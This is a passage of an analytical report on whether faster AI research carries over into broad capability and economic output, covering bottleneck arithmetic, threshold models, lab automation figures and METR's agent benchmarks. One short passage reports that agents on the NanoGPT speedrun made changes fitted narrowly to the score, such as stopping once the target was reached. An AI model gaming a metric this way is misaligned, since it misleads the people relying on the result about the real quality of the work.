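# Whether gains in AI research carry over to the wider economy, and how to judge it

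## The question, and the links between AI research and economic output

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, such as designing a training method or writing the code that runs it. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. In 2026, the leading laboratories report that their own AI systems do a steeply rising share of it, while most of the executives researchers have surveyed report no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. Coding activity has certainly increased. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, counted 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026). But commits are saved changes rather than finished products, so this increase does not mean that there is five times as much useful software.

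Many forecasts assume that faster AI research will soon improve what AI can do everywhere, and so raise economic output. In this report, "translation" means this carry-over from AI research to the wider economy. Translation could fail because AI research is unusual work. It is done on computers, and a machine can check many of its results within minutes. Nursing, selling and running a building site don't share these features, so an AI system could become superb at AI research while improving slowly at those jobs.

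*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two possible futures. In one, AI becomes extremely capable at mathematics and coding, but the economy carries on as before. Electric light had a similar limit: it was a major advance, but people with enough lamps do not keep buying more. In the other, AI remains far from doing most jobs but gets very good at coding and AI research. Ten million digital researchers then improve AI inside a datacentre while daily life looks unchanged. Less than a year later, 300 million smarter-than-human AIs start working on chips, robots, science and eventually the rest of the economy. Both futures begin with fast AI research and little change in the economy, so the contrast between the two in 2026 is consistent with either. Telling them apart requires examining the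 steps by which AI research affects economic output.

### The chain

A gain in AI research passes through several stages before it reaches national output. For each stage, the table lists the usual measures and an invented example of a gain that reaches that stage but goes no further.

| Stage | What people measure | How a gain could stop here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research gain | Researchers' speed or output with AI against without it (uplift); the share of code that AI writes | Engineers write code twice as fast, then wait for chips to run their experiments |
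| Algorithmic efficiency | The training compute that a fixed level of capability requires | The old model costs half as much to train, and nobody trains a better one |
| Capability on tested tasks | Benchmark scores; time horizon | Scores rise on problems with known answers and nowhere else |
| Capability on untested tasks | Results on new tasks, from fields that the developers did not train for | The system handles a tidy trial case and fails on a firm's real files |
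| Finished work | Jobs that a client accepts, counting the time for checking and repair | A report takes an hour to draft and two weeks to approve |
| Firm output | Sales or value added, often per hour worked | One firm wins customers from another, and the total stays the same |
| National output | GDP, GDP per hour and total factor productivity | The gain reaches people as a better free service, which GDP mostly misses |

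Laboratories hold most of the data for the first two stages and choose what to publish. Statistical offices cover the last two, with a delay. Less is measured in between. The word "untested" is slightly awkward there, since the only way to learn about such tasks is to test some of them.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. They add that a fuller measure would include what models can do beyond predicting text. This matters because GPT-2 is useless for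 nearly any paid job, and reducing the training time needed to match it does not change that.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems and an answer key. Cunningham and colleagues name two common measures of capability, both of which they regard as flawed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. The time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

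Benchmarks tend to use verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing a function that must pass twenty automatic tests or producing a formal proof. Sunehag describes a large recent case of a formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours and producing some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The release included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Days earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that solving such problems is mainly a proxy for gaining understanding, and that a solution from inside a closed, enormously expensive system would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag leaves the matter open, and reports that one paper used the result to prove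 something further the next day. The proof is easy to check, but people disagree about how much of the value of solving the problem came with it.

Narrow capability is ability at the tasks that improve AI algorithms, such as making a training program run 20% faster on the same chips. Broad capability is ability at the full range of tasks that produce economic output, such as settling an insurance claim when half the documents are missing and the customer is angry. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two sharply, which they call a strong simplification. They find it plausible that a narrow acceleration would spread to easily checked work in general, including much of mathematics and coding. That work has economic value, so the acceleration would have some effect on the economy, though a very uneven one, and progress might later spread to tasks that are harder to check.

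Productivity, the measure at the far end of the chain, is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. A bakery that makes 100 loaves in ten hours of labour has a productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it buys a second oven and makes 120 in the same ten hours, productivity rises by 20%, but part of the increase comes from the extra oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose a country's output grows by 2%, hours worked stay flat and capital grows by 3%. If capital earns a third of national income, economists attribute one percentage point of the growth to capital and the other to TFP. Because datacentres are capital, an AI building boom can raise output per hour without raising TFP, so a claim about "productivity" needs to specify which measure is meant.

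Firm output also needs its own label, because output in the model of Cunningham and colleagues can stand for either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. An AI company whose revenue grows can buy more chips and train better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening, whether or not GDP changes.

### How much gets through

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other inputs held fixed. If 1% more spending on advertising raises a shop's sales by 0.2%, the elasticity of sales with respect to advertising is 0.2. In symbols, for an output Y and an input X:

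elasticity = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

Pass-through measures the strength of translation at one link as the percentage change downstream for each 1% change upstream, with other inputs held fixed. When measurements go wrong, it is usually because other inputs changed too. For example, if a laboratory adopts AI tools in the same year that it triples its stock of chips, progress will speed up, but a simple before-and-after comparison will count some of the chips' effect as the tools' effect.

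The pass-through for a whole chain is the product of the pass-throughs at each link. The table has seven stages, and so six links. If, for illustration, every link passed on 0.7% for each 1% it received, the chain would pass on 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 0.12% for each 1%. A 10% research gain would then raise national output by a little over 1%. Real links could pass on more than they receive. One near-zero pass-through is enough to bring the product close to zero, even if the others are high.

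The ECI has no natural zero, so "1% more capability" means nothing on that scale, and effects have to be stated per point of the index. Two studies can agree about the facts but report quite different pass-throughs because they measured capability on different scales.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that improves slowly and so limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. The standard arithmetic goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a program. Let a job take one unit of time. A share s of the work becomes k times faster and now takes s/k. The rest still takes 1 − s. So:

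speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the work in a job becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is about 5.3 times, and it cannot exceed ten however fast that 90% becomes.

The formula also shows why a pass-through estimated from early data can mislead. If AI can speed up half the work, the first 1% gain in speed on that half makes the whole about 0.5% faster. After the tenfold gain, that half takes only 0.05 of the original time, out of a total of 0.55, so another 1% gain makes the whole about 0.09% faster. Applying the early figure at that point would overestimate the effect more than fivefold.

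Cunningham and colleagues apply the same structure to AI training. Suppose that training needs two processes whose compute use adds up, and AI helps to improve only one of them. As that process uses less compute, each further percentage gain in its efficiency adds less to overall efficiency, and the effect tends to zero. They also give an example with a hard ceiling, in which a kernel (a low-level program that runs on the chip) already works at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

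The economist Robin Hanson uses a tractor as an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a huge improvement in one usually makes the tractor only slightly better.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same, but people change how they do a job when the price of one part falls. A programmer who can get code almost free may build five versions of a feature and keep the best, instead of spending a week in meetings choosing one. Coding then replaces some of the meetings, and the gain is larger than the formula allows. The gain can also be smaller if someone has to review everything the AI produces, because that adds to the slow part of the job. The share s also rises as AI systems learn more kinds of task, and optimists expect this to overcome the limit.

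### How the argument developed

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good, a British mathematician, argued that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it might not, if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Good's argument also doesn't address whether gains in AI research carry over to the wider economy, because it assumes a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity from the outset. A machine that surpasses people at designing machines but little else could still design better machines, but whether it would raise output in the wider economy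 is an open question.

The economist Robert Solow, who had worked out the method behind TFP in the 1950s, remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. A technology can evidently spread for years before its effect shows up in aggregate productivity figures, so a null result at one date is weak evidence about the next decade. Solow's remark is less useful for judging whether a particular technology's effect is delayed or just small.

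In late 2008 Hanson argued about Good's idea with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", in which one AI project would pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours, though he later added that two years would be enough for his argument. He expected this because of feedback. An AI that improves the algorithms it thinks with is like a bondholder who reinvests the interest and gets exponential growth, instead of spending it and getting the same ten dollars every year. Yudkowsky did not believe, however, that an equation as simple as compound interest could describe a real self-improving AI.

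Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". He cited Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and working hypertext in 1968, lost most of its funding a few years later, and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. If AI systems improve by accumulating content that many developers share, the whole sector could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others. He also distrusted the mathematics, because a model containing only two things that speed each other up produces infinite growth, while in real growth dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, and the result is usually just exponential.

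Yudkowsky had a good reply to part of this, which was that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that AIs together will not outrun people. The two also measured capability differently. Hanson treated it as something like economic product, while Yudkowsky looked at how well a mind searches for solutions and expected the product to follow. Hanson's later restatement, *Foom Debate, Again*, adds a base rate. Many dozens of factors have come and gone in the past few million years, but only three transitions (to humans, to farming and to industry) raised overall growth suddenly and permanently. Hanson acknowledges that three cases make this a weak guide.

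Neither side paid much attention to the possibility that an AI might improve only at research, though Hanson mentioned in passing that the scenario would worry him less if intelligence had many dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues formally modeled that possibility in September 2026. In their model, narrow capability feeds back into research and broad capability feeds into output, so narrow capability can accelerate without broad capability. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to a fully autonomous process. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors list abilities specific to R&D, along with shortages of data and compute, among the reasons an acceleration might die down. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

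## The condition under which research accelerates and the economy does not

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, the condition for AI research to accelerate differs by a single term from the condition for broad capability to accelerate. Deriving that term requires no algebra harder than adding and multiplying percentages.

### The loop through research

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for its improvement in a year. In the simplest version, from a standard 1995 model of innovation, Ȧ depends on the number of researchers and on A. Earlier progress may make the next improvement easier, because researchers have better tools, or harder, because they have used up the easy ideas. The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, here called a, measures the net effect.

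The threshold for a is 1, because the growth rate of A is Ȧ divided by A. Suppose A rises by 1%. If Ȧ also rises by 1%, the ratio stays the same and A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If Ȧ rises by 1.2%, the growth rate goes up by about 0.2%, so the next 1% arrives sooner. If Ȧ rises by only 0.6%, growth slows with every step. In the model, an elasticity above 1 therefore means that growth keeps accelerating even with the number of researchers and the stock of chips held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that a is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries have had to keep adding researchers just to grow steadily.

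AI research is different because its product can do some of the research. Call AI capability C. A 1% rise in A raises C by c%, and each 1% rise in C raises Ȧ by b%. Elasticities multiply along a path and add up across paths, so the total elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is:

E = a + (b × c)

Research accelerates by itself when E exceeds 1. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.4 for b and 2 for c, E is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so progress speeds up. Without the loop through capability, it would slow down. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that E is currently below 1. In a note for METR, two of them call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress (b) the most uncertain relationship in the model.

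As AI improves, b may shrink, because a shortage of people, of chips for experiments or of chips to run the AI researchers could become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) reduces AI's effect on any research field to the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. For AI research, nobody has established how strong the bottlenecks are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

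*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the loop differently, into gains in efficiency and gains in capability. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips, which works like population growth. Greater capability lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. A lasting acceleration needs both. If the tasks left to people shrink too slowly, they take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace. Adding more automated researchers may not help much by itself either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the usual forecasts model how fast research effort can grow, but not how fast the ability to use so much effort at once can grow.

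### What crossing the threshold means

Even with a constant E of 1.2, A would become infinite at a definite date, five years away if A started out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. This won't happen, so E can hold at that value only for a while, around the present level of A. Forecasts that extend it can still be dramatic. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years if AI took over all of AI R&D, returns to research stayed at recently estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

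*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how much the prediction that A becomes infinite depends on the choice of formula. If Ȧ is proportional to A × log(A), then E is always a little above 1 and growth speeds up forever, yet A never becomes infinite. The essay also adds a limit that the usual equations omit, which is the time needed to train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, A does not become infinite at any finite date.

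Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a closely related threshold of 1 by comparing the gain that returns to research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only the part of the gain that survives review, integration and training counts. Burtsev also finds that fast growth in a laboratory's figures does not show that its system has crossed the threshold, since more money and chips also produce fast progress. A system that has just crossed it may look ordinary for some time. In Burtsev's analysis, the industry as a whole can also be above the threshold while each laboratory is below it, if improvements spread between laboratories.

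Feedback can matter even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's simulations, which uses invented parameters, the system never crosses the threshold, but with feedback it reaches a fixed level of capability in about year 21 instead of year 24.

### Splitting capability in two

So far C has done two jobs: it has helped with research, and it would also produce economic output. Cunningham and colleagues give the first job to narrow capability, C1, and the second to broad capability, C2. In the condition for research, C1 simply replaces C:

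E = a + (b × c1)

Here b is the effect of narrow capability on Ȧ, and c1 is the effect of A on narrow capability. C2 does not appear because it has no effect on Ȧ. E would be the same even if AI systems got no better at nursing or selling for ten years.

Broad capability still depends on A, however. Let p be the pass-through from A to C2. Then:

growth of C2 = p × growth of A

If p is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever research does, so the split matters only if p changes as A rises. The superelasticity, s, is the percentage change in p for each 1% rise in A. It has this name because p is itself an elasticity.

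The new condition follows in two steps. When A rises by 1%, the growth rate of A changes by (E − 1)%, as before, and p changes by s%. For small changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors, so the growth rate of C2 changes by (E − 1 + s)%. Broad capability therefore accelerates when:

E + s > 1

Research can accelerate while broad capability does not when E is above 1 but s is negative enough that E + s is 1 or below.

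With illustrative values of E = 1.2 and s = −0.3, a tenfold rise in A multiplies A's growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, so research moves 58% faster. The growth rate of broad capability falls to about 0.79 of its initial value (10^−0.1). The table extends the example to a hundredfold rise in A, with E and s held constant and p starting at 1.

| | Start | A up 10 times | A up 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
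| Growth rate of A, relative to the start | 1 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| Pass-through from A to C2 (p) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Growth rate of C2, relative to the start | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Level of C2, relative to the start | 1 | 5.3 | 12 |

As the bottom row shows, broad capability, C2, is more than five times higher after the tenfold rise in A, and anyone using these systems at work would notice a large improvement. But it has not accelerated in the sense of a rising percentage growth rate. C2 grows at a slightly lower rate than it did at the start, though it gains about four times as much per year in absolute terms because its base is much higher. With these numbers, C2 can never exceed about 28 times its starting level, however high A rises.

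Cunningham and colleagues suggest one reason p might fall: scaling up training could be enough to overtake people at optimising algorithms, but not in other practical fields where data are scarce. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. An AI system that tunes training code can generate its own data by running the code and timing it. There is no comparable source of data for a task like calming an angry customer on the phone, and a better algorithm can't learn from calls that nobody recorded.

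### Growth spurts and ceilings

Research itself can run into a similar problem when AI improves only one of two processes that training needs. If A1 and A2 are their efficiencies and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let both start at 1, which makes A equal to 0.5, and let AI raise A2 alone.

| A2 | Overall efficiency A, relative to the start | Gain in A from a further 1% rise in A2 |
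| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| no limit | 2 | 0 |

A tenfold improvement in A2 makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement in A2 can more than double overall efficiency. The pass-through from A2 to A also has a strongly negative superelasticity. For overall efficiency to accelerate, the total elasticity of improvements in A2 has to exceed 1.5 at the start of this example and 1.91 after the tenfold rise. But that elasticity is falling, because capability depends on A, and A has almost stopped responding to A2. The result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a time and then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the neglected process.

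Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a real case of weak pass-through. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. It made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Training Gemini is expensive enough that a 1% cut still saves a lot of money, but anyone who took the 23% as the gain in training speed would overestimate that gain about twentyfold.

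A natural ceiling also limits the gain. For example, a kernel already at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. If that kernel took up 40% of training time, reaching the ceiling would cut total time by 20%, which makes training 1.25 times as fast. Other parts of training have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further, so a ceiling on one kernel doesn't show how much training as a whole can improve.

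Compute can also limit capability. In the appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute for the better algorithms to use. Past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. Perhaps that is only because developers were building them, in which case AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find methods that suit smaller runs.

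Spurts can also come from the kind of idea that AI finds. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a cheap robot that picks only the apples it can reach. If the robot reaches a share λ of the apples, then:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−h − r) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here h and r stand for the human and robot effort so far, each multiplied by how fast it finds apples. However large r becomes, the robot can't reach the upper apples, so people have to pick them. Once the robot has cleared the lower branches, progress returns to the old human rate, with more apples already picked. A new model that reaches higher produces another jump. These jumps could become self-sustaining, but only if each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it.

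The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, fits this picture. The AI systems' improvements that Cunningham and Shetty examined sped up training by about 1% each, for example by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. A new optimisation method from human researchers cut the time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. METR (2026) then set agents to work on a recent record of about 86 seconds. Human contributors need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents were better value at first, but their gains flattened out, and people overtook them at budgets of $3,000 or less. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) sees the same pattern more widely, in that an agent can either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all.

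These runs tested agents working alone on one small problem, and a person working with an agent might do far better. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only noise, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. If agents' abilities grow that quickly, one spurt could begin before the last has run out, and overall progress would look smooth and rapid. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly argues that, across a whole research process, tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

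### Where the model is weakest

Real skills do not divide as cleanly as C1 and C2. Planning a month of experiments takes much the same abilities as planning a month of any other work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI able to take over research completely would need to manage long projects, work with teams and operate ordinary software, and that by then it would already have automated many routine jobs. On this view, C1 cannot get far ahead of C2. For example, the article lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and classes only six as needing abstract reasoning alone.

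I don't think the example carries over well to AI research, where nobody has to prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials.

The point about long projects and teamwork carries over better. Even so, research accelerates if E exceeds 1, and AI could achieve that without doing every part of a researcher's job. If optimising things that a machine can score is enough to push E above 1, C1 can pull ahead. If research soon stalls on the parts that need judgement, C1 can't pull ahead, and neither research nor the economy accelerates.

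Treating A as a single number is another simplification. A faster kernel and a new way of learning may both count as a doubling of efficiency, but they could affect broad capability very differently. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will be good at the algorithmic progress that benchmarks capture and worse at the breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new settings. To represent this, they would need to combine their model of two capabilities with their model of two algorithms, which they leave for future work.

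They also describe how the gap could close suddenly. A narrow system designed only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model while people use it. A model using it could learn a job in an insurance office by observing a few dozen claims, roughly as a new employee does. The shortage of data that held p down would then matter much less, so p would jump, and past values of s would not have predicted it.

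Broad capability can also accelerate while research slows down as A rises. This happens if E is 0.9 and s is +0.3, because E is below 1 but E + s is 1.2. After a tenfold rise in A, research grows at 0.79 times its old rate and broad capability at 1.58 times its old rate, the same two results as in the earlier example, but swapped. A self-sustaining acceleration in research is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for broad capability to accelerate.

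The outcome then depends on s, which nobody has measured for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero for capability as a whole, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a roughly constant number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This trend is reasonable evidence about benchmarks but weak evidence about C2, which includes all the work that benchmarks leave out.

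The choice of scale affects s, as it affects any pass-through. For example, an index of broad capability might go from 100 to 110 to 120 as A doubles twice. If C2 is the index itself, it rises by 10% and then by 9.1%, so p is falling and s is negative. If C2 is the exponential of the index, which is how the paper treats the Epoch index, each doubling multiplies C2 by the same factor and s is zero. The paper proposes defining broad capability by its economic value, so that output is proportional to C2. This settles the scale, but it also makes "capability" depend on every obstacle between a capable system and a sale, such as checking, approval and slow adoption.

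Even with an agreed scale, s would be hard to estimate because it is a change in a slope. At s = −0.3, the pass-through falls by about 19% each time A doubles, and detecting that requires good figures for both C2 and A at several dates. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole of training, 3.5 times a year and 10 times a year. For the same rise in broad capability, these would give values of p that differ by a factor of about 1.8. A constant error in p would cancel out in a comparison of one year with the next, but the compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain, so there is little reason to expect the error to have stayed constant.

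## Measuring the gain in AI research itself

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress comes from AI companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies release this information voluntarily and patchily, and it isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

The figures that do come out can look contradictory. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published all of these about its own research:

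| Kind of measure | Anthropic's figure | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Over 80% | The share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Bounded task | About 52x | How much faster Claude made a small training program run |
| People's estimates | About 4x | Staff output with AI compared with no AI |
| Pace of progress | No sustained doubling | The effect of AI on how fast models improve |

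The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the technical report released with the model, is the source for the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is the source for the other three, and all four can be true at once.

### Who does the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines, and Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generated some of the remaining code. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

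In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The fifth that Claude didn't write is still 1.6 times the 2024 total, so Claude's code seems to have mostly added to the earlier work rather than replaced it. Automatically generated code makes the exact split uncertain, but Claude's 80% share of the code clearly doesn't mean it took over 80% of the old workload.

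Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review has already become a bottleneck there, and some of the extra code is probably worth less than the code people used to write. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the gain was more reliable software rather than four years of saved salary.

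In September 2026 Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which sorts research work by how much of it AI handles. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at a level where AI collaborates or leads, and none was at AL5.

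Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company cautions that laboratories have no standard method for doing this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

The 26% measures a share of work, not how much faster research goes. If that work took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74, by Amdahl's formula). The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work at AL3, or smaller, because supervision takes time. It depends a good deal on whether the 26% includes the tasks that were delaying the rest.

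In *Research acceleration*, an early-September post, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

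Anthropic and OpenAI count successes differently, so their success rates are not comparable. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the user made no corrections, while OpenAI's successes include many that a person helped along. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by a Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

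### Why bounded tasks overstate the gain

Anthropic repeats one test with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

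The multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up and recommends comparing models with one another, or with the skilled person. The gains are far smaller on code that people have already optimised. In METR's NanoGPT speedrun tests, Claude Opus 4.8's final version was about 1.5% faster than the record it started from, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

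Human improvements to NanoGPT also became more expensive. Up to about the nineteenth record, each 1% improvement cost roughly $200 of labour, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already worked out. After that, it cost roughly $2,500. An AI system that has absorbed the research literature should do very well in the cheaper early phase, which makes up most of a test that begins with unoptimised code.

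In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, an agent is like a cheap robot that clears only the branches it can reach, so its gains do not keep adding up. If an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it a second time does not double the gain, because the second run searches the same low branches. Earlier work by agents reduces an agent's advantage over people, but earlier human work does not, because people pick high and low apples alike. A test on code that no agent has touched will therefore overstate what agents can add to a laboratory's own training code if agents have been working on that code for a year or more.

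Bounded tasks also don't test whether AI can choose what to work on. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed, where 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

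A fixed target also encourages shortcuts. On NanoGPT, some of the agents' changes worked only because they were closely fitted to the score that ends the race, such as stopping as soon as the program reached it. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data.

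This kind of search is possible because each variant is cheap to test. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Frontier laboratories can also test some of their work cheaply, such as methods for running a finished model more efficiently. But METR notes that laboratories may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they learn how well a new way of training a frontier model works.

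Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 51%. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these moments. In 127 others, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues include the 64% in their list of the best evidence for acceleration without mentioning how Anthropic picked the moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

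### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers experiments as well as the agent's running costs. METR recommends starting from a problem that people have already heavily optimised, so that the easy gains are gone.

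METR gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days, with 32 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) for experiments. It then re-ran every solution that claimed progress more than 40 times, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR estimates that all human work on the speedrun has taken about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it.

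The weak point is the human side of the comparison. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated about 140 hours for six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. It also asked a Claude model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The two sources agreed poorly on individual records. One contributor remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments where the model saw about seven hours of work. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. The horizon is very sensitive to this figure:

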